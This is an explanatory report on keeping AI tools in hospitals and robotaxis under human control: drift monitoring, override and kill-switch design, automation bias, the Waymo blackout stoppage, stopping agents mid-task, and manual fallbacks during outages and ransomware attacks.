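For a slow system, suppose a hospital's sepsis model begins to raise twice as many alerts per patient, and managers expect nurses to start ignoring them after two weeks. A weekly report takes up to seven days to show the increase. A doctor and a data analyst need two days to decide whether to pause the alerts, and ward managers need one more day to arrange extra observations. The total is up to ten days, within the two-week limit. If the decision has to wait for a committee that meets every 30 days, the total could reach 38 days.

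The time available to detect a failure and trigger the fallback depends mostly on sensors in a truck and on who is allowed to decide in a hospital. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, advises buyers to agree in advance on how to spot failures and who can authorize withdrawing a device, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is also looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices in use.

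### The University of Michigan's sepsis alert

The University of Michigan paused alerts from its clinical sepsis model in April 2020 after the hospital's patients changed. Drift is the suspected cause, but *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* measured only the number of alerts, not their accuracy. The researchers add that even accurate alerts might not have been appropriate during the pandemic, because many hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

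Nurses' complaints prompted the pause, which came three to four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 admission. The study's weekly figures, combined for all 24 hospitals, can be used to estimate when an automatic monitor would have raised an alarm.

| Week beginning, in days from first COVID-19 case | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 921 | 9% |
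| 7 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 1,478 | 23% |

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when a weekly figure is a third above its average for the eight weeks before the pandemic. For the share of patients with an alert, that threshold is 12%. The figure for the week beginning on day 14 exceeds it, so the alarm would come on day 21. For the number of alerts, the threshold is about 1,230 a day, and the alarm would come on day 28. The second alarm would come later because the number of patients in hospital was falling, which partly hid the increase in alerts per patient.

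Even the better monitor would have given at most a week's warning before Michigan's pause. A daily check might have given more. These thresholds were also chosen with hindsight, and Michigan's own figures may have differed from the combined ones.

Hospitals have since dropped AI tools for more ordinary reasons. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own products had made redundant. Those withdrawals provide little evidence about whether hospitals can detect drift.

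### How many hospitals monitor their models

Estimates of how many hospitals did post-launch monitoring of predictive AI in 2024 vary widely. *Are hospitals actually using AI?* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives 79%, while *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives 58.1%. Both appear to draw on the same national survey, and the lower figure may count only hospitals that monitor all or most of their models. ASTP/ONC likewise found that most hospitals did some monitoring but fewer did it for all or most models.

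Huang and colleagues found that 70.7% of hospitals using machine learning had checked all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024, up from 62.6% a year earlier. But the share of hospitals that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%, and those hospitals would not know whom to ask about an unannounced update.

Hospitals also have a growing number of models to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025. The surveys rely on hospitals' own answers and do not show whether the monitoring would catch a failure in time. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found little evidence from mature monitoring systems in routine care.

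### Missed failures and false trips

A sensitive threshold catches failures sooner but also causes more false alarms, because normal variation alone can trip it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model with an AUC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks. AUC is a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period, so a rule that stopped the model whenever its AUC fell below 0.68 would have tripped even though overall performance had held steady.

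In a hypothetical X-ray service, an AI labels 1,000 chest X-rays a week as normal, but 5 of them are actually abnormal. After the hospital replaces a scanner, the number of missed abnormal X-rays rises to 20 a week. Radiologists recheck a random sample each week and stop the AI if they find too many errors.

| X-rays rechecked per week | Errors that stop the AI | False trips per year | Average time to catch the fault | Extra missed patients by then |
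|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 4.7 | 1.7 weeks | 25 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.7 | 3.1 weeks | 46 |
| 200 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.8 weeks | 26 |

With 100 rechecks, raising the limit from two errors to three avoids four false trips a year, but the AI misses 21 more patients before anyone stops it. Doubling the sample detects failure almost as quickly as the two-error limit, with about one false trip a year, but radiologists have to read another 100 X-rays each week. If a false trip means reading 1,000 X-rays by hand for a few days, the larger sample may still be the better choice.

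False trips also wear down the people who have to respond. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023. Engineers may likewise come to ignore a drift monitor that keeps raising false alarms. One remedy is to set a low threshold that prompts an investigation and a higher one that stops the AI.

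### Responding in steps

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's four steps for responding to AI incidents let a hospital act on weaker evidence than a full shutdown needs. For the note-taker in the earlier example, which writes up 600 consultations a day and saves four minutes on each, the continuity plan for each step might look like this. The times are invented.

| Step | Action | Continuity plan | Extra clinician time per day |
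|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | Process only 300 consultations a day | Clinicians type the other 300 notes | 20 hours |
| Restrict inputs or outputs | Leave drugs and doses out of the notes | Clinicians enter them by hand, at a minute a note | 10 hours |
| Reduce capabilities | Produce transcripts but no summaries | Clinicians write summaries from the transcripts, at three minutes each | 30 hours |
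| Shut down | Turn the tool off | Clinicians type every note | 40 hours |

Later steps do not always add more work than earlier ones. If the tool is recording wrong doses, the first step would only halve the number of wrong notes, while the second removes the dangerous part and adds half as much work. Staff should therefore choose the step that fits the fault instead of always starting with the first.

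Limiting an alert can make it worse. Many hospitals mute repeat sepsis alerts for a time to reduce the burden on staff. When *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* modelled muting at one health system, the Epic model's AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, because early false alarms silenced later alerts that came closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that mutes an overactive alert therefore needs nearly the same extra observations as one that turns it off.

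The Council's guide leaves hospitals to set the thresholds for each step. It advises them to define how much a model's performance may vary, revalidate the model when drift exceeds that amount, and suspend it if the risk of harm outweighs the benefit. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* similarly recommends "stop rules" and clear responsibility for monitoring.

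Hospitals also depend on suppliers to report faults. The Council suggests contracts that require notice within 2 to 24 hours, depending on severity. The hypothetical hospital could tolerate wrong outputs from its sepsis alert for 2 hours 40 minutes, and even a two-hour wait for notice would use up most of that time. It would therefore need its own monitor and permission to go straight to a shutdown.

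## Designing a manual override that works in time

A hospital that detects a fault in its sepsis alert at 2 am still needs somebody on duty who can stop it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to provide a way to stop them, but each hospital or warehouse has to decide who may use it and how much that person can stop. Rejecting one alert is a much smaller step than turning the tool off on every ward.

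### Four levels of override

| Level | Suitable when | Who decides by day | Who decides at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | It is wrong for this patient or order | The person who would act on it | The same |
| Correct one output | Most of it is usable | The person who would act on it | The same |
| Pause the tool for a ward or site | Several outputs are wrong, or local data have changed | Charge nurse or warehouse shift manager | The same role on the night shift |
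| Stop the tool everywhere | The fault could affect every site | The tool's clinical or technical owner | Duty manager, with an engineer on call |

Correcting an output can be harder than rejecting it. Rob Allen, who runs the US hospital group Intermountain Health, gives an example in the American Hospital Association article *Avoiding Missteps*. A nurse had written that housekeeping was turning over a room, and an AI summary reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". Rejecting the whole summary also discards its accurate parts. Correcting the one sentence keeps them, but the correction also has to reach any handover note or letter that already contains the mistake.

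One person should be able to pause a tool, but restarting it should require the owner's agreement and revalidation. If a charge nurse pauses a working sepsis alert by mistake, the ward does some unnecessary observations, but patients may be treated late if she has to find a second person before pausing a faulty one. This rule assumes that the tool's fallback state is safe, so a nurse who switches off the AI on a ventilator must know that the machine will continue on its preset.

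Before anyone uses the control, it should show which wards and patients the stop will affect, what will replace the AI, and whether any action is in progress. Afterwards it should confirm that the tool has stopped, and show when it stopped, who stopped it and what is still running. Old scores should disappear from the screen or carry a clear warning. Otherwise a nurse who starts work an hour later may mistake a low score from before the stop for a current one.

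### Planning the "kill switch" before launch

Some health systems now design the off switch before they launch a tool, Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, citing Hasan Ahmad, a doctor at Parkview Health, and other health IT leaders. According to the blog Awesome Capital (2026), UCHealth in Colorado has an immediate kill switch for the AI agents it uses in scheduling, billing and other administrative work. UCHealth also keeps full audit logs and gives the agents no access to ordering. New agents start in a "shadow-like mode" and gain autonomy only after they prove accurate. These are the organisations' own descriptions, and they don't include how long a stop takes in practice.

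A hospital has good reason to settle this before it signs the contract, when it has more influence over the design, because a supplier may offer only one switch for all customers or all sites. The number of tools also matters. CommonSpirit Health, a group of 150 hospitals, tracks 260 active AI tools, according to AHA. No duty manager could remember 260 procedures, so a large hospital group needs one list and, as far as possible, one way to stop everything on it.

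The same article describes ANNA, an AI assistant at WellSpan Health that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, or about three a minute if spread evenly. At that rate, a faulty version would make or take nearly 100 more calls during a half-hour search for the right person.

### What has to be true for an override to work

A manual override works only if a person notices the problem, understands it, has the authority to act, can reach the control, has enough time, and does not expect to be penalized for using it. If each of these six conditions held on 90% of occasions, independently of the others, the override would work about 53% of the time.

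*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, which studies the effects of the AI industry, opens with a nurse called Susan arriving for a shift she had asked not to work. She had noticed and understood the AI scheduling system's mistake and had a week to fix it, but she could not find anyone on staff with the authority to override the system. Susan is a fictional composite of real nurses' experiences, so her story is not evidence of how common the problem is. A hospital could avoid this particular failure by printing on every rota the role and phone number of the person who can change it.

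Wells and Park, who held focus groups with nurses, also found that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for a tool's mistakes. A nurse in that position may reasonably hesitate to override the tool.

In *Risky Business*, a survey by the US union National Nurses United, about two-thirds of nurses said that computer-generated ratings of how much care patients needed did not match their own assessments. About 29% said they could not override AI ratings they disagreed with. The union campaigns for limits on AI, and the nurses who answered may not be typical. The union also reports that nurses at one hospital prepared to picket before managers issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours. Shin, one of the nurses, said they would still have to enforce the memo themselves.

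An AI alert can also reach a nurse as an instruction from a colleague. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a Nevada nurse, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on a woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared. The charge nurse then told him to take the patient to a room immediately. A nurse who rejects the flag at that point has to dispute a senior colleague's order during an emergency, which takes more confidence than dismissing a message on a screen.

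Nursing unions have asked for protection for nurses who override AI (OR Manager, 2025), but extra work can also penalize an override. If a nurse can accept a suggestion with one click but has to type for three minutes to reject it, rejecting 20 suggestions in a shift takes an hour. A short list of reasons, with an optional comment, would give the hospital most of the same information.

### Automation bias

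People often fail to notice an AI error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 46%.

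Explaining an AI model's output may not do much to help clinicians catch its errors. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients described in written cases. Accuracy was 73% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard model and fell by 11.3 points with one the researchers had deliberately biased. When clinicians also saw which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model, accuracy was only 2.3 points higher than with that model alone, a difference that could have been due to chance.

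Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 such doctors in Pakistan. One group received sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%.

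All three experiments used test cases with far more errors than a working tool should make. On a real ward, clinicians can examine the patient and ask a colleague, which might help them catch mistakes. But errors are rarer there, so staff may have stopped looking for them. For the riskiest decisions, a hospital could ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, though this would use some of the time the tool was meant to save.

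### What override rates can and cannot show

Hospitals often record how many suggestions staff override, but the rate alone is a poor measure of how well staff catch wrong suggestions. Suppose a dosing tool makes 1,000 suggestions on each of two wards, and 50 on each ward are wrong. Staff on each ward override 100, a rate of 10%. On the first ward, they catch 40 of the wrong suggestions and override 60 good ones. On the second, they catch 5 and override 95 good ones, which is no better than picking at random. The first ward therefore acts on 10 wrong suggestions and the second on 45.

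A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high one. The tool may be accurate, staff may trust it too much, or they may have no way to override it. Ignored alerts need a separate count, because a nurse who never saw an alert has not overridden it. Override rates are more useful as a warning, because a sudden rise suggests that something has changed. A pharmacist or senior clinician has to review a sample of both accepted and rejected suggestions to find out whether staff are overriding the right ones.

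### The Waymo stoppage in San Francisco

An override can also fail because too many requests for human help arrive at once. This happened to Waymo's AI-driven robotaxis in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. When a car's software can't determine what to do, the car sends a request to a remote human assistant, who gives advice but doesn't steer.

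Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it was first deploying the service. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a power outage. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting at intersections, which added to the congestion.

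The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals detected |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; emergency dispatchers begin calling its hotline |
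| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks it; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

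During the outage, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. After the other stops, somebody collected the car, which happened at least 63 times according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The SFCTA wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, and one car could stop several times. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

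The company and the city also disagree about how much the stalled cars affected emergency services. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told the state regulator the cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo later said it knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved. SFMTA counted at least four incidents in which crews moved Waymo cars, and seven in which the cars blocked public transport. Dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city acknowledged that its records could not separate all the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

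Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. The timeline supports much of this criticism. Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend service after requests surged, and reports peaked after the suspension because cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mayor also had to phone Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be removed.

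Some experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raised that possibility but also suggested that Waymo might have sorted and assigned requests poorly when there were too many. He noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might need to free particular cars first. Waymo itself blamed the surge in requests, and it has since adopted a triage system, SFCTA reported.

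California's regulators have since addressed these issues through new rules rather than a ruling on the blackout. The rules, announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, and give first responders access to a manual override. Under the 30-second rule, the dispatchers would have waited at most about 15 minutes in total across their 31 calls.

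The state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the passenger service, asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions and then approved an expansion of the service in August. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) makes no finding on the blackout. San Diego's transit agency had cited the stoppage in a protest, but CPUC staff replied that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). CPUC's draft *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published in September, does not list stoppages among its issues either. The DMV did bar Waymo from the state's freeways in November, but the reason was that its cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

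### How a queue defeats an override

Suppose ten supervisors can clear a total of 300 requests an hour, and normal demand is 100 an hour, which keeps them busy only a third of the time. Then a power cut raises demand to 900 requests for one hour. The supervisors clear 300, which leaves 600 waiting. When demand returns to 100 an hour, they can reduce the queue by only 200 an hour, so it takes three more hours to clear.

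If the supervisors answer requests in order, every minute of the surge adds two minutes to the wait. A car that asks for help five minutes into the surge waits ten minutes, and one that asks at the end waits two hours. The average wait over the four hours is one hour.

| Response | Largest queue | Time to clear it after the peak | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 600 | 3 hours | 2 hours |
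| Twice as many supervisors | 300 | 36 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cars resolve half of the surge requests themselves | 150 | 45 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cars resolve three-quarters themselves | Almost none | Almost none | A few minutes |
| Pause after 15 minutes, with no new requests | 150 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

Reducing requests works better than doubling the staff, provided that the cars can make those decisions safely themselves. Waymo did this by creating a way to mark a blackout area, which gives its cars more context and reduces the need for confirmation. It also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. In the example, an alert set at 30 waiting requests would sound three minutes into the surge, when a new request would wait six minutes. The last row of the table is optimistic because cars may still need help on their way to a parking place.

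Triage lets supervisors answer the most urgent requests sooner, even if the queue stays long. If 45 of the 900 requests come from cars blocking an ambulance or fire engine, supervisors can deal with those first using only 15% of their time. Someone still has to recognise which cars are in the way, and Waymo's emergency hotline was overloaded too.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a robotaxi company has enough remote staff. Waymo (2026) said in February that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If all 829 cars in the blackout area had asked for help at once and each request took two minutes, 70 assistants would have needed about 24 minutes to answer them, even if they ignored every other city. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that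 answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often remote staff intervene. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

Hospitals face the same problem if an AI tool passes uncertain cases to staff. A dosing tool might normally refer one order in ten to a pharmacist. If a fault in the laboratory feed makes the tool refer every order, the pharmacists will suddenly have ten times as many to check. The hospital should decide in advance how long that queue may get before staff pause the tool and go back to ordinary prescribing.

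### Stopping an AI agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as placing orders or changing records, with little or no human involvement. If someone stops it between steps, the result can be worse than if it had finished or never started.

Suppose an agent switches a late antibiotic order to another supplier. It cancels the first order, places the second, updates the record of expected deliveries and notifies the pharmacy. If a manager stops it after the first step, no antibiotics are on the way, but the record still lists a delivery. The pharmacy has no reason to order more. A stop procedure for such an agent could be:

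1. Block the agent's access to the ordering and record systems. A message telling it to stop may arrive too late, and won't necessarily stop other agents or jobs it has started.
2. Let any single action already in progress finish or fail, so that the system doesn't save half a record.
3. Compare the agent's log with the records of the systems it was using. The log may show that it sent an order, but not whether the supplier accepted it.
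4. For each unfinished task, decide whether a person should complete it, undo it or leave it as it is.
5. Tell anyone who may have acted on the agent's changes.

Undoing an action usually requires a new action to counter it. If the agent cancels an order by mistake, the hospital can try to place it again, but the supplier may have sold the stock. Restoring a patient database to its state an hour earlier would also delete what nurses and doctors had entered since, so staff should correct the agent's entries one by one and keep the originals visible. Every order needs a unique number so that a person or restarted agent repeating a step doesn't buy the same medicine twice.

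*Healthcare AI Governance* (Hughes, 2026), an opinion piece by an AI product leader, proposes basing an agent's permissions on how reversible its actions are. Hospitals more commonly base access on how sensitive the data are, but an agent with access to little private information could still cancel a vital delivery. Under Hughes's proposal, an agent could draft a drug order without approval because a person can delete the draft. It would need approval to send the order because nobody can reverse it once a nurse has given the patient the drug.

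Whether an agent's mistake can be undone before it does harm also depends on how soon somebody notices it. Yale New Haven Health has an agent that answers, classifies and closes IT support tickets, according to Awesome Capital. Staff can easily reopen a ticket, but if the agent closes one that reported a broken sepsis alert and nobody notices, patients could come to harm before it is reopened.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take unchecked keeps the cleanup manageable. If an agent changes 20 records a minute and staff take ten minutes to notice a fault and stop it, they have 200 records to check. At three minutes each, that takes ten hours. If the agent has to wait for a person's approval after every 50 changes, staff have at most two and a half hours of checking to do.

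## Running a hospital without its AI

When an AI tool is switched off, staff have to do its work themselves. Almost all the published evidence on how well they manage concerns electronic record systems, not AI, but in both cases people lose a computer that did part of their job. Larsen, Rao and Sasangohar's review of research and news reports, *Understanding the scope of downtime threats*, points out that staff then have to use paper methods they rarely practise.

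### What a usable fallback contains

A downtime procedure stored only on the hospital's intranet may disappear along with the tool. During cyberattacks, hospital staff have lost the online protocols they used for urgent conditions, according to *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. Each ward or department therefore needs the following on paper, or on a computer that works without the network:

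- criteria for the decisions the AI was supporting, such as the pulse and breathing rate at which a nurse should call a doctor
- forms with a space for everything the computer normally fills in or checks, including the patient's identity number, weight and allergies
- a read-only copy of the records, showing when it was last updated
- a list of roles, including who declares the start of the fallback, who collects the forms and who briefs the next shift
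- a source of extra staff, with phone numbers and an estimate of how many people the work will take
- a rule for which work to postpone

Clinicians should agree in advance how to decide which patients wait. The cyberattack review describes a cancer service that had to ration chemotherapy when its systems went down. Visits to its infusion centre initially fell by 63%. The service sorted patients into tiers, giving priority to those with an organ at risk or worsening pain.

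The pack should also cover an outage of several days. In a Swedish county of 457,000 people, the electronic health record system was down for days with no clear timetable for repair, according to *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*. A ward can get through one evening if staff stay late, but by the second day it needs a new rota.

No standard pack suits every hospital. AMC PSO's *EHR Downtime* (2017), a set of consensus guidelines for unplanned outages of electronic health records, says hospitals can accept, modify or reject its recommendations depending on their resources and patients.

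### Alerts, scans, doses and notes

If a ward loses its alert for deteriorating patients, nurses can go back to regular observations and a printed score based on pulse, breathing and blood pressure. The main drawback is the extra time. Suppose a ward has 30 patients, a set of observations takes five minutes, and nurses normally observe each patient every six hours. Moving everyone to four-hourly observations adds 60 sets a day, or five hours of nursing. If nurses do this only for the ten patients who worry them most, the extra work falls to an hour and 40 minutes, but they may leave out somebody the alert would have caught. A list of risk scores printed at the start of each shift would help them decide whom to visit first, though it soon goes out of date.

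How much protection patients lose when an alert is unavailable depends on how good the alert was. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an independent test in which a sepsis model already in use had an AUC of only 0.63. A hospital with a model that weak might lose little by going back to observations.

Losing basic monitoring is more serious. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* analyses an incident on 18 January 2026, when a heart intensive care unit lost data from its central patient-monitoring system. A unit in that position needs more staff near the beds because nobody can rely on the central screen. When call alarms failed during cyberattacks, some wards gave patients bells and whistles to call for help.

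Without AI triage, radiologists go back to reading scans in order of arrival, or by the urgency the referring doctor put on the request. Suppose 40 head scans are waiting, each takes ten minutes to report, and the thirtieth shows a brain bleed. A radiologist working in order would reach it after nearly five hours. A radiologist who first spent one minute checking each scan for bleeds would find it within half an hour. This check would delay the routine reports by about 40 minutes. Radiographers, who take the scans, can also phone the radiologist if they see something alarming.

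Reading scans without AI works only if doctors can still open the images, and preferably the patient's earlier ones too. The cyberattack review describes injuries that doctors missed because they could not easily view the scans. Radiologists are much better off when an AI triage tool fails but the image archive keeps working.

Dosing support is harder to replace, because a small arithmetic error can be dangerous. During cyberattacks on cancer services, clinicians have had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Intensive care units also rely on computers for many dose calculations. A printed table is safer than mental arithmetic, even if it is less precise. For a hypothetical drug given at 5 mg per kilogram, a table might list 375 mg for everyone from 70 to 79 kg. A 70 kg patient would get 7% more than the exact dose, while a misplaced decimal point could give ten times the correct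 dose. Lighter patients need narrower bands, because a 40 kg patient in a band from 40 to 49 kg would get about 12% too much.

A second person should work out the dose separately rather than check the first person's calculation. Both need the patient's weight, kidney function and allergies. One hospital in the cyberattack review found that if staff missed an allergy on admission, they were unlikely to catch it later on the ward. For drugs where a dosing table would be too crude, such as some chemotherapy, staff can either call a specialist pharmacist or postpone the treatment.

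Note-taking is the easiest of the four functions to do by hand, but clinicians at the hypothetical hospital in the earlier examples would together need 40 extra hours a day to type full notes, or 20 if a shorter template halved the work. The template should keep the diagnosis, any change in medicines, pending test results and the follow-up plan, since the next clinician may act on these. Dictation is a poor choice as the only backup because cyberattacks have disabled dictation systems too.

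Clinicians can type straight into the record system if it still works, but if they have to use paper, someone must copy the notes across later. Hospital staff interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* described copying notes after their shifts.

### What happened when record systems failed

Many hospitals have downtime procedures that staff don't follow. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Larsen and colleagues, who searched 80,381 patient safety reports and found 76 that explicitly described an event during record-system downtime. In 35 of these (46%), the hospital either had no downtime procedure for the situation or had one that staff didn't follow. Only 21 (28%) indicated that staff had carried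 out the procedure successfully.

Nearly half of the reports, 37, concerned laboratory orders and results, and another 11 concerned medicines. Staff often had trouble identifying patients and passing on clinical information. People file such reports when something goes wrong, so an outage in which the paper forms worked would probably not appear in the data, and 46% is not the failure rate for all downtime procedures.

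A large intensive care unit at King's College Hospital in London had problems during an eight-hour outage despite having a plan. Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019), report that staff could open an offline chart on any networked computer if the server failed, or print the chart from designated computers if the whole network failed. But the network failed only partly, and staff took time to work out whether the network or the server was at fault. Meanwhile, the read-only data became less reliable, and the unit switched to paper late.

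The day shift then handed over to the night shift during the outage, and staff lost track of key facts about patients. Lalmahomed and colleagues conclude that the handover should have prompted an earlier switch to paper. Transferring prescriptions was slow and prone to error, and it took up the informatics team's time. The unit had tested the plan from end to end, but the tests missed many of these problems.

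A hospital can avoid the first delay by basing the decision to start the fallback on what staff can see, and leaving engineers to find the cause afterwards. For example, the rule might be to start once a tool has produced nothing for 30 minutes, or as soon as it stops if a handover is due within two hours.

Planned outages go more smoothly. Severance Hospital in Seoul, which has 2,462 beds, shut down its record and ordering systems for 90 minutes from 2 am on Sunday 13 August 2023 to replace its servers. As substitutes, Jo and colleagues had prepared a read-only copy of the records and an emergency prescribing app that ran inside Microsoft Teams, which the hospital already used for messages. Staff had held training sessions and mock drills, and they loaded the latest patient list just before the shutdown.

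There were 1,936 inpatients and 32 emergency patients that night. During the outage, 282 people opened the prescribing app, and doctors issued 22 prescriptions: 10 for medicines, 9 for laboratory tests and 3 for other examinations. Nurses took an average of 8 minutes 3 seconds to confirm a prescription, and the average time from the doctor's order to completion was 18 minutes 40 seconds. Afterwards, the app emailed the details to the prescribers so they could enter them in the main system.

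Jo and colleagues judged that these times did not seriously hinder care. But they did not time the same tasks on paper or on the normal system, so we can't tell from the figures whether the app was faster than paper. The hospital had also chosen one of its quietest hours, with only 22 prescriptions in 90 minutes. The app needed the internet and Microsoft's cloud, so a wider failure could have disabled it too.

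The staff survey is more worrying, because 59 of the 93 people who replied had never written or carried out a prescription by hand. Only 11 thought they could always do so during an outage, while 74 would need written guidelines and 8 thought it impossible. Twenty-six said their departments were not prepared for manual prescribing. A third of the users answered, and they may not be typical, but most of them would need a printed guide.

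An outage can slow a hospital down even if it harms nobody. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which surgical patients exposed to downtime of electronic health records spent 10% longer in the operating room and 4% longer in hospital afterwards.

These findings apply to AI to different degrees. A late start, a bad handover or unpractised staff could undermine any fallback. Problems with patient identity and lost test results matter less if only the AI has failed, because the records and the laboratory system still work. Losing automated checks is a risk whether all the systems fail or only the AI does. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology* notes that downtime partly or fully disables electronic safeguards, while copying by hand creates more errors for them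 to catch. If a dosing tool also warns about drug interactions, those warnings stop when it fails, so the paper form needs a box for that check.

### Deaths during ransomware attacks

The CrowdStrike study counted hospital services that stopped responding. Research on ransomware has gone further and measured what happened to patients.

The most detailed study is *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay that links a database of attacks to Medicare claims. It covers 74 attacks that affected 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers compared patients who were already in hospital when an attack began with patients discharged in the preceding five weeks. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker, so they made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that had not been attacked, and took the difference between the two comparisons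 as the effect of the attack.

Deaths in hospital rose by an extra 0.77 percentage points, or about one more death for every 130 patients. This relative increase of 20.7% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.07). Compared with hospitals that were attacked later, the increase was 1.2 points, or 36%. In the 31 most severe attacks, which diverted ambulances or delayed planned care, the relative increase was between 36% and 55%.

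The same team's published version, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), reports an overall increase of 34–38%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). According to the cyberattack review, the team attributed 69 to 76 deaths of Medicare patients to the attacks, or about one a month.

The cause of the extra deaths is less clear. The working paper found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Hospitals without working computers may have been slower to discharge people, so some dying patients who would normally have gone home or to a hospice died in hospital instead. That would raise the number of deaths in hospital but not the total. Delayed treatment could also have killed patients who would otherwise have recovered, and the results fit a mixture of the two explanations.

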